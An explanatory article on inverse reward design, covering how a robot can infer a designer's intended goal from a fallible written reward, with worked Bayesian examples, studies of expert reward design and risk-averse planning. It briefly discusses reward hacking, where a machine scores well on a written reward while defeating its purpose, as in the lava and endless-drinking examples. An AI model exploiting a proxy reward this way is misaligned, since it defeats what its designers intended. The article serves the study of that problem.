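# Inverse reward design and learning from the reasons behind human choices

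## What does it mean to treat a choice as evidence?

Inverse reward design is a method in artificial intelligence for inferring what a person wants a machine to do from the reward function the person wrote for it. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to a whole course of behaviour, with higher numbers meaning better. The method is a form of reward learning, in which researchers infer a person's goal from what the person does, such as showing a robot how to carry a cup or picking the better of two answers from a chatbot. Researchers assume that the person chose this act over others because it served some goal, so an observer can infer the goal from the act.

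*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces its method with a story. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot, Rob, that has to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and penalises grass, and she trains a perception system to tell the terrains apart. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which Alice never thought of. The perception system has no category for lava and outputs a meaningless classification, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary number. Rob may well drive into the lava as a result.

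It is clear what Alice wanted, but not how Rob should treat the reward function she wrote. If it defines Rob's goal, then driving into lava is not a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the reward function as an "observation" about what Alice wants. She wrote it with lawns and paths in mind, so it is poor evidence about lava. This view needs to be worked out formally before anyone can build a robot that uses it.

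### States, features and rewards

A state is a snapshot of the situation, here Rob's position on a grid of terrain cells. An action, such as moving one cell north, leads from one state to the next, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A feature is a measured property of a state or trajectory, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Much of the field works with linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

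reward of a trajectory = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose Alice's reward function gives 20 points for reaching the target and takes off 1 for each step and 2 for each cell of grass. For simplicity, suppose also that Rob's sensors can count lava cells. Alice's function has no term for lava, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If she had thought about lava, she would have taken off 100 for each cell.

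| Route | Steps | Grass cells | Lava cells | Reward as written | Reward as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Round by the path | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Through the lava | 4 | 0 | 2 | 16 | −184 |

The proxy reward is the function Alice wrote down, and the intended reward (called the "true reward" in many papers) is the function that captures what she wants. The two agree on every route she considered when she chose her weights, but differ on the one route she hadn't considered.

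Carelessness is only a small part of why such gaps appear. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex for anyone to write down exactly. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) note that even experts commonly arrive at reward functions by trial and error. They propose a more orderly procedure. The designer lists the objectives of a task, asks why each one matters, and then looks for a way to measure the answer. For a car, the reason to avoid traffic and construction is to save time, which trip duration in seconds measures well. The reason to drive safely is to avoid collisions, for which they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This is a looser measure, since a car could presumably keep its jerk low and still hit a cyclist at low speed.

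The linear form is a further simplification. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes it as a common way to keep reward inference tractable and explainable. However, it depends heavily on the choice of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if Rob received terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to what Alice wants, in which case better inference of the weights would not help.

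### Updating on a choice

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for learning from evidence. An observer assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by how probable the observed event would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a woman can walk to work across a lawn or round it by the path. An observer thinks it equally likely that she cares about the grass and that she doesn't. If she cares, she goes round on 90% of mornings; if she doesn't, she goes round on 30%, to chat with a neighbour. This morning she goes round. The probability that she cares and goes round is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that she doesn't care and goes round is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that she cares therefore rises to 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. If she goes round again tomorrow, it rises to 90%.

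If a fence blocks the lawn, she takes the path whether or not she cares. Both hypotheses give that choice a probability of one, so the observer learns nothing from watching her. How much a choice reveals depends on what else she could have done and how differently the two hypotheses predict her choice. The observer likewise learns nothing about Alice's attitude to lava from her reward function. She designed it for a world without lava, so she could have written the same function whether she dreads lava or doesn't mind it.

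### The noisy-choice model

The 90% and the 30% in that example came from nowhere. An observation model supplies such numbers in a principled way, by stating how likely each choice is under each possible intended reward. The usual model goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), so that

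P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of reward, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) of picking the better one. This is 50% at β = 0, where the person picks at random, 73% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as every alternative's. This extracts the most information from each choice, but a single mistake by the person can then permanently rule out the correct hypothesis.

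A value of β is meaningful only relative to a unit of reward. Someone with β = 1 who faces options five units apart behaves exactly like someone with β = 5 who faces options one unit apart. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) states more generally that choices identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

The argument for using an exponential goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. It assumes that the odds of picking A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards, and that adding other options doesn't change those odds. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and if better options are also more likely to be chosen, that function must be an exponential. Pitis points out that the argument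 needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the condition, so the case for the exponential is weaker in pairwise comparisons, where researchers use it most. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently, as the most random pattern of choice open to a person whose picks fall short of the best by a set amount on average.

The condition about the menu fails when options are similar to one another. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of the same answer. The formula gives those ten about 91% of the probability and the one distinct response about 9%, even though there are only two different answers. *LESS is More* (2020) raises the same problem for models of human behaviour in robotics, where the options are whole trajectories. It proposes that a person first picks an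 attribute and then an option that has it.

A more troubling objection is that people's errors are not just random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that researchers who use a single fixed β treat every departure from the better option as if it were. Psychologists have found that people err in particular directions. For example, they weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Random errors average out as choices accumulate, but if the model leaves out a bias, more data only makes the observer surer of the wrong reward.

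### Bits

Researchers compare how much different choices reveal using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none.

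Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, with a 90% chance of being right. The report reduces uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. In reward learning, the intended reward corresponds to the coin and the person's choice to the report, and the mutual information is usually called information gain.

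A choice provides more information when β is higher. Suppose an observer thinks A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B, and then watches a person choose between them. The choice provides no information at β = 0, 0.16 bits at β = 1, and 0.94 bits at β = 5. At β = 1, the observer would need at least seven choices to collect one bit, and more in practice because the information from successive choices partly overlaps.

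Information gain is an average, and a particular choice can leave an observer less certain than before. If the woman who walked around the lawn on the first two mornings cuts across it on the third, the probability that she cares about grass drops from 90% to 56%, and the observer's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 0.99.

### Preference, intended reward and reason

Alice watches recordings of two of Rob's routes, one across the lawn and one along the path, and picks the path. We can learn more than one thing from her choice.

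Her preference only ranks the path above the lawn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, a mathematical ordering of two options that may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement.

The intended reward is far broader, because it ranks every trajectory, including those that nobody has tried. Alice's one preference establishes only an inequality within it. The path took four more steps and avoided four cells of grass, so if she chose without error, a cell of grass must be worse to her than a step. We can't tell from her choice whether it is twice as bad or fifty times as bad.

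Her reason is the consideration that led to her choice. She may have just sown the lawn, or she may know that mud clogs Rob's wheels. Either reason would produce the same preference and could produce the same weight on grass. If the ground then freezes, the mud is gone but the seedlings remain, so an observer who knows only the weight cannot tell whether Rob may now cross. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a model without the reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

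An engineer might answer that mud and seedlings are just two more features, each with its own weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this reply has considerable merit but is not enough. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires estimating what the other person was trying to do, which takes much more than reading a measurement. A weighted sum also assumes that a person can always trade one value against another. The engineer's answer will probably work for Rob's lawn, provided someone thinks to include mud in time.

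### From revealed preference to reward design

Economists were the first to develop a theory of how to infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 under the name of revealed preference. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first, and if she is consistent, she will not reveal the opposite on another day. In 1967 Sydney Afriat gave the exact conditions under which a finite list of purchases fits some utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods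 for extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the field still has. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where people can show the right trade-offs more easily than they can write them down.

All of this work took behaviour as the evidence. The idea that a designer chooses a written reward, and can choose badly, has a separate origin. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) pointed out that the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, did not explain where the reward comes from. The paper simulated a creature whose fitness rose with each time step on which it was not hungry. Thirst did not reduce its fitness directly, but a thirsty creature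 could not eat. Of 3,240 candidate reward functions, the one that led to the highest fitness penalised being hungry and thirsty five times as heavily as being hungry alone, and it beat every function that rewarded only fitness itself. The best reward to give a learner can thus differ from the goal it serves, and choosing that reward is known as the reward design problem. *RDA* (2026) restates the problem for the case where the designer gives an instruction in text or video and a system has to find the reward function. Singh and colleagues assumed that the learner is limited and the designer searches for the reward that suits it best, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the designer as limited and asked what her choice of reward function reveals about the goal she had in mind.

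## How does inverse reward design infer the goal behind a written reward?

Inverse reward design infers the intended reward from the written one, so it needs an account of how the designer chose what to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapt theirs from the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues. The designer, Alice, has an intended reward and a set of proxy rewards that she could write. She also has a world model, which includes the states, the actions open to Rob, and the probability of each next state after each action, but not the reward. Her agent model gives the trajectories Rob would follow under any proxy. Her task is to write the proxy whose trajectories score highest by the intended reward.

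In the inverse problem, Rob knows all of this except the intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, lists what Rob is given: the proxy Alice wrote, the proxies she could have written, the training environment and the agent model. Rob also has a set of candidates for the intended reward and must assign each one a probability.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Alice should write a reward function even if Rob won't follow it to the letter, because people often find incentives easier to express than behaviour. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly, so people who demonstrate a task with one usually give it a series of waypoints and let a controller move between them. With a proxy reward, Alice states the incentives and Rob works out the movements.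 She also only needs to get the incentives right for one environment.

Inverse reward design infers the intended reward by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward when the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher on the intended reward.

### The likelihood and the posterior

Let F(p) stand for the average feature counts of the trajectories that Rob follows in training under proxy p, for example four cells of dirt and none of grass. Let w be a candidate for Alice's intended weights, and let w · F(p) be the linear reward that w gives to those counts. It measures how good Rob's training behaviour would be if w were what Alice wanted. Putting it into the noisy-choice model gives the likelihood:

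P(Alice writes p, if she wants w) = exp(β × w · F(p)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = sum of exp(β × w · F(q)) over every proxy q she could have written

Bayesian updating then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate once Rob has seen p:

P(Alice wants w, given that she wrote p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · F(p)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the candidate's starting probability, and ∝ stands for the final rescaling.

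Alice's weights affect the inference only through the behaviour they produce in training. If she had written a penalty of 100 for lava but her training map had none, Rob would behave there exactly as if she had written zero. F(p) would be the same, so the penalty would provide no evidence about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, treating rewards that lead to the same training behaviour as equally likely "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". That seems wrong for a designer who deliberately included a penalty for lava.

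### A worked example

Suppose the training map has two routes. Route A crosses four cells of dirt, and route B crosses two cells of grass. Alice can write either a proxy that sends Rob along A or one that sends Rob along B, and she writes the one for A. Rob considers three candidates for her intended weights, assigns them equal prior probability, and sets β to 1.

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Likelihood of the proxy for A | Posterior |
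|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, −6) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 50% |
| (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.881 | 50% |
| (−3, −1, 0) | −12 | −2 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

Under the first candidate, Alice writes the proxy for A with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.881. Neither route crosses lava, so the second candidate gives the same probability. Under the third, A is ten units worse than B, so she writes the proxy for A only about once in 22,000 times. Rob is now almost certain that Alice minds grass more than dirt.

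Rob has learned nothing about lava, because the two remaining candidates, which differ only in their lava weight, are still equally likely. The probability that lava is bad rose from a third to a half only because the candidate Rob ruled out had a lava weight of zero. If (−3, −1, −6) had been a fourth candidate, the probability would have been a half both before and after. Rob stays off the lava because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this remaining doubt with a planner that avoids risk.

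### Why the normalising term is hard to compute

Z(w) is the normalising term, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to one. It differs between candidates, so it can't be ignored as it can in many Bayesian calculations, where such a term is the same for every hypothesis. Suppose Rob adds the candidate (−0.1, −0.1, 0), under which Alice hardly minds any terrain and slightly prefers B. The top of the fraction is exp(−0.4), or 0.67, compared with exp(−4), or 0.018, for (−1, −3, 0). Without Z(w), Rob would think the new candidate 37 times as likely, only because its penalties are small for every route. Dividing by Z(w) gives the new candidate a likelihood of 0.45, about half that of (−1, −3, 0).

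An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected a mistake here because Bayes' rule sums over intended rewards, while the paper was summing over proxies. The calculation needs both sums, since the sum over proxies is part of the likelihood and the sum over intended rewards is used for the final rescaling. The reviewer revised the score after the authors explained this.

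The sum was easy to compute with two proxies, but the paper's harder tests use 50 features. With only ten possible weights for each feature, Alice could have written 10⁵⁰ different proxies, and Rob would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore offer two ways to approximate the sum.

One is to sample. Rob draws N reward functions at random, plans under each, and uses them in place of the full set:

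Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w · F(w)) + sum of exp(β × w · F(wᵢ)) over the N samples

In the extra term at the front, F(w) is what Rob would do in training if the candidate w were itself the reward. "Inverse Reward Design" reports that including this term helped. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the whole sum, and F(w) gives the largest term since it is by definition the behaviour that scores highest under w. Rob plans only once for each sample, so each further candidate adds just one planning problem.

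This formula has appeared in several forms. The conference version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues omits β from the extra term, which is equivalent only when β is 1. One text of the preprint also omits the exponential. This must be a misprint, because w · F(w) is −4 for (−1, −3, 0) in the example, and such a term can make the total negative, but a sum of probabilities cannot be negative. The formula appears as above in another text of the preprint and in the dissertation.

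The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(w · features of t) over every trajectory t), raised to the power β

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way of inferring weights from demonstrations, would then produce the same posterior from β identical demonstrations. Rob plans in the training environment under Alice's proxy, records the resulting feature counts, and infers her weights as if she had demonstrated this behaviour β times. A higher β means that Rob trusts Alice more as a designer.

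In the example, the approximation agrees with the exact formula at β = 1 but not at β = 2, where the exact odds of (−1, −3, 0) against (−0.1, −0.1, 0) are 2.4 to 1 and the approximation gives 3.8 to 1. The approximation overstates the evidence here because it counts one choice by a more reliable designer (β = 2) as two choices by a less reliable one (β = 1).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that whatever all the routes have in common does not affect the exact posterior or this approximation. If every route starts with the same two cells of gravel, the gravel cancels out of the fraction and Rob learns nothing about it.

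### Testing the assumptions

Rob must know the training environment as Alice pictured it. Suppose someone has dug up the grass on route B without Alice's knowledge, leaving two cells of dirt. If Rob uses the real map, Alice appears to have chosen four cells of dirt over two. That choice has a probability of 0.88 if her weight on dirt is +1 and only 0.12 if it is −1, so Rob concludes that she likes dirt. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies designers with mistaken beliefs of this kind. It proves that in some cases no reward function that meets the designer's expectations in the world she imagines also meets them in the robot's actual world. Rob would then fail to meet her expectations if he followed such a reward literally, however well he had inferred her weights.

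A single training environment may also reveal very little. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation. Suppose Alice writes a reward for a second map, where one route crosses two cells of lava and the other crosses four cells of dirt, and her reward yields the dirt route. The probability of (−1, −3, −6) then rises from 50% to 98%. Hadfield-Menell reports that in studies with people, this approach made rewards easier to design and improved the robot's performance in new environments. However, it can teach Rob about lava only if someone thinks to include a map with lava.

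Rob also needs to know which other proxies Alice could have written. If nine of the ten led to route A, her choice of one of those nine would be weak evidence of what she wants. The odds of (−1, −3, 0) against (−0.1, −0.1, 0) would fall from about 2:1 to 1.1:1. Real designers don't choose from a list, so someone has to decide what the list contains, and the strength of the evidence depends on that decision.

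Linear rewards cannot express some goals. If the features count how often things happen, a weighted sum cannot distinguish drinking before eating from eating before drinking. One alternative is a reward machine, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes as an explicit representation of a reward function's logic. A reviewer asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues whether their method could extend to logical constraints. In principle it could, since the likelihood requires only a score for the behaviour that each proxy produces. However, the space of candidates would be much larger, and Rob would have to plan for every sample drawn from it.

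The candidates must also include the intended reward, or something close to it. If Rob's list in the worked example had left out (−1, −3, −6), Rob would have been 99.99% sure that the intended reward was (−1, −3, 0), and so that lava was harmless. Rob couldn't have told from the posterior that the right answer was missing, because the probabilities add up to one whichever candidates are on the list.

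The prior is a related problem, because it alone determines what Rob believes about lava. One reviewer asked how to handle it, while granting that there would be no universal answer, and the paper does not give a general one. Shi and Knox avoid using a prior by keeping a region of weights that fit the designer's stated preferences and narrowing it with further comparisons, but Rob then cannot tell which of the remaining weights are more probable.

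Inverse reward design doesn't need the maximum entropy assumption, under which Rob follows better trajectories more often but not always. The agent model can be any rule that links proxies to behaviour. In the worked example, each proxy leads to a single route. But Rob does need to know what behaviour Alice expected from her proxy, and that may depend on which learning algorithm she was using.

Finally, the likelihood assumes that Alice's mistakes are independent and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and leave systematic errors to future work. Their experiments also did not use rewards written by people with a task to solve. In the simpler tests they drew the proxy at random, and in the harder ones they set it themselves, at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One reviewer asked for a test with a reward obtained from a person.

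### How experts write reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people design rewards. The 30 participants, most of them doctoral students, came from four American universities and had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. The task used a version of Singh and colleagues' simulation of a creature that cannot eat while thirsty. The score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the creature was not hungry.

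Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants thought aloud, trained at least three creatures, and could win a $10 bonus if theirs finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

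Food and water lay in two corners of the grid, and the reward function was supposed to work for all 12 possible arrangements. Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted function and compared that behaviour's performance with the best possible. Of the 30 functions, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 failed to express the task, even though a simple reward of one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise would have worked.

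Booth and colleagues see these results as support for inverse reward design. The results do support the idea that a written reward is fallible evidence of a goal, because many of the functions worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, as Alice's did when Rob met lava. It is less clear that they support the key assumption. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new creature, so the hard layouts were part of the training environment. Most of the functions failed in at least one hard layout, and five failed even in the easy ones.

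More damagingly, the mistakes followed a pattern. Most participants (83%) set rewards according to how good it was to be in each state, but a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that quenching thirst mattered more than eating, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. Their reward function gave 0.3 points for every step on which the creature was hungry but not thirsty, and the best strategy under it was to stay at the water and drink forever. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for that state was "not the way to go", but still submitted a function that gave it 0.5.

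Given the function that gave 0.3, inverse reward design with a perfect planner as the agent model would infer that the participant probably wanted endless drinking, because that is what the function leads to. A higher β would only strengthen that inference. An observation model in which people rate states one at a time would come much closer to the truth. Booth and colleagues suggest building a method on top of inverse reward design that allows for people's systematic errors in this way.

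A perfect planner may be the wrong agent model here, since the participants watched creatures that were still learning. The choice of algorithm makes a large difference. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with different values of the discount factor, which sets how much a learner cares about later rewards. The functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

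In the study with people, 22 participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried another function that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms in favour of one that scored 1,031. To work out what such a participant was aiming for, an observer would need to know which algorithm the participant was using.

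The study covers one small task, and the participants had only an hour. But the simple conditions should have made the job easier. The researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

### Helping the designer or repairing the reward

Some recent work tries to reduce designers' errors before any inference takes place. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between trajectories. It tested the measure with 11 practitioners, who chose reward functions for the same hungry and thirsty creature on behalf of another person. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants used the measure while tuning rewards for a simulated lunar lander. Their final reward functions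 led to more successful landings than those of unaided designers, and they rated the mental workload 30% lower. Such help should make the key assumption more accurate, because designers would be less likely to submit a reward that produces bad behaviour in training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops inverse reward design's assumption that a written reward produces nearly optimal behaviour, because the rewards in its tests do not. Its method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction. It trains a machine on the current reward, then asks a person to compare the resulting trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-built one. Where the person agrees with the written reward's ranking, the method tries to leave the reward unchanged. Where the person disagrees, it favours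 lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, because written rewards usually go wrong by scoring bad behaviour too highly. The process then repeats with the corrected reward.

In tests on problems known for reward hacking, where a machine scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose, this method consistently did better than learning a reward from comparisons alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. It also needs no prior, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider hard for people to supply. But the tests generated preferences with a formula much like the noisy-choice model, so they do not show how well the method works with real people, who make systematic errors. It also corrects only behaviour that someone has seen. Alice would need a recording of Rob driving into lava, at least in simulation, before she could object to it, whereas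 inverse reward design can treat the lava weight as uncertain before Rob has encountered any lava.

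## What should a machine do when the intended reward stays uncertain?

After the lava calculation, Rob has two candidates for Alice's intended weights on dirt, grass and lava, (−1, −3, −6) and (−1, −3, 0), and no reason to favour either. Suppose he now comes to a fork where the short way crosses one cell of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses five cells of dirt.

| Route | Reward if lava costs 6 | Reward if lava costs nothing | Average | Worst case |
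|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | −7 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Detour | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Rob drives through the lava if he chooses the route with the better average, but goes around it if he chooses the route with the better worst case.

Rewards here are linear, so a route's average score equals its score under the average weights, (−1, −3, −3). Rob therefore acts exactly as he would if he were certain that lava's weight is −3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging because it discards the uncertainty that their method was designed to capture.

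Standard decision theory does recommend averaging, and the short way is four units better than the detour if lava is harmless and only two units worse if it isn't. But the even odds reflect only Rob's prior and his list of candidates. If the list had also included a lava weight of −100, a probability of just over 1% for that candidate would have made the detour better on average, and Rob has seen nothing that could show whether 1% is too high or too low.

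### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidate weights from the posterior and score each route by its worst case within the sample. They do this in two ways:

Per trajectory: score = lowest value, over the sampled w, of (w · features of the whole route)

Per time step: score = sum over the cells of the lowest value, over the sampled w, of (w · features of that cell)

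The per-step version is more pessimistic because it can use a different candidate for each cell. Suppose Rob is unsure about both lava and ice. Under one candidate, the penalty is 6 for lava and 0 for ice. Under the other, it is 0 for lava and 6 for ice. A route over one cell of each has a total penalty of 6 under either candidate, so its per-trajectory score is −6. Its per-step score is −12, a total that neither candidate gives. Rob would therefore prefer a detour of eight dirt cells under the per-step rule, but not under the per-trajectory rule.

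Despite this apparent flaw, the per-step version was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because Rob works from a sample. Per-trajectory planning needs a single sampled candidate that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain, whereas per-step planning can use a different one for each.

Oddly, the advice from both versions also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose Rob scores each route by how much better it is than the detour. The detour then scores 0 under both candidates and the short way scores −2 or +4, so Rob takes the detour. If he scores each route against the short way instead, the short way gets 0 and the detour gets +2 or −4, so he takes the short way through the lava. Alice's preferences and Rob's beliefs are the same in both cases. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because changing the zero shifts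 every route's average by the same amount.

Worst-case planning therefore needs a reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three. One sets the reward of the starting state to zero under every candidate reward function, which encourages Rob to stay put when he is very unsure. Another uses the average feature counts from training, so Rob falls back on routes like those he would have taken there. The third compares each route with all the other available routes, using the normalising term from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

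Using the training feature counts as the reference worked best. At the fork, this adds 4 to every score, because Rob's training route crossed four cells of dirt and both candidates score each cell of dirt at −1. He still takes the detour. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity between their training and test maps, where Rob could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best reference to vary from case to case. A robot in a place with no familiar routes would need a different reference.

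### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design combined with worst-case planning in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which Rob entered any lava.

In two simpler conditions, Rob had features that identified the terrain. In one, he had a lava indicator that never came on in training. In the other, he had two sensors that both correctly identified dirt, grass and the target in training. On the test maps, one sensor mistook lava for the target and the other mistook it for grass. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for a lava cell that is closer than the real target. Under inverse reward design, the intended reward is equally likely to rely on either sensor, so a cautious Rob goes to the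 target on which both sensors agree.

Two harder conditions removed the indicators. Rob instead received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and no feature represented lava. In the raw-observation condition, the written reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. In the classifier condition, a classifier labelled each cell as one of those three terrains, and the reward depended on the labels.

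Rob entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when he followed the written reward literally. Raw observations gave about the same results as the terrain indicators, even though nobody had built a feature for lava. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had no label for lava and was likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the shares but don't give the numbers. The axis reaches 40% for the simpler conditions and 80% for the harder ones. One reviewer asked what the error bars meant, but the published caption does not explain them.

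The measure also favours caution, because it ignores whether the robot reached the target and how long it took. A robot that never left its starting cell would have got a perfect score. Lava was the only new terrain on the test maps, and it was always bad. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing options on the two simpler conditions, then reported results on those same conditions, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

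### The cost of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid good surprises too, such as "a giant pot of gold". Suppose the unfamiliar cell at the fork is worth either −6 or +50, so the short way scores either −7 or +49. Even if +50 has a probability of 99%, worst-case planning sends Rob on the detour unless the sample of candidate rewards happens to leave out the −6. With a probability of 1%, the −6 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 10 samples and a 63% chance of appearing among 100.

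An alternative is to start from the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement among the candidates:

score = average reward − c × variance of the reward

For the short way across the lava, the average is −4 and the variance is 9, so Rob takes the detour whenever c is above 1/9. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) compared this rule at c = 1 and c = 100 with worst-case planning over 10 and 100 samples. The rule with c = 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. In example runs of the rule with c = 100 and of worst-case planning with 100 samples, the robot tended to stay near its starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

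The variance rule is also flawed, because it penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. If a cell is equally likely to be worth +10 or +50, the average is 30 and the variance is 400. At c = 1, Rob would avoid the cell even though its reward is high under both candidates. Under worst-case planning, he would go straight to it.

The main argument for accepting such losses is that some mistakes are permanent. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that learning algorithms often favour options they know little about, on the assumption that later gains will make up for early mistakes. But careful driving later can't make up for a fatal crash. Plaut therefore recommends doing nothing when the evidence is insufficient. This works for Rob, who can stop in front of the lava, but not for a car on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous too.

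### Asking about poor options

Rob could also ask Alice about the lava. If she answers truthfully, he takes the detour half the time, for −5, and the short way half the time, for −1. His average is −3, compared with −4 if he plans on the average and −5 if he plans for the worst case. A question that costs Alice less than one unit of reward is therefore worth asking. (Letting her switch him off is another way to defer to her.)

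*Active Inverse Reward Design* turned this idea into a method in 2018. In its main example, Alice designs an assistant that buys flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks the job is done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant hasn't wrongly chosen one so far, but it makes that mistake on the next set of flights.

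Inverse reward design can't fix this, because it learns only that the $7 flight was the best of the first set. In the new method, Alice chooses between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to the $6 flight, which is overnight, and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is what she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

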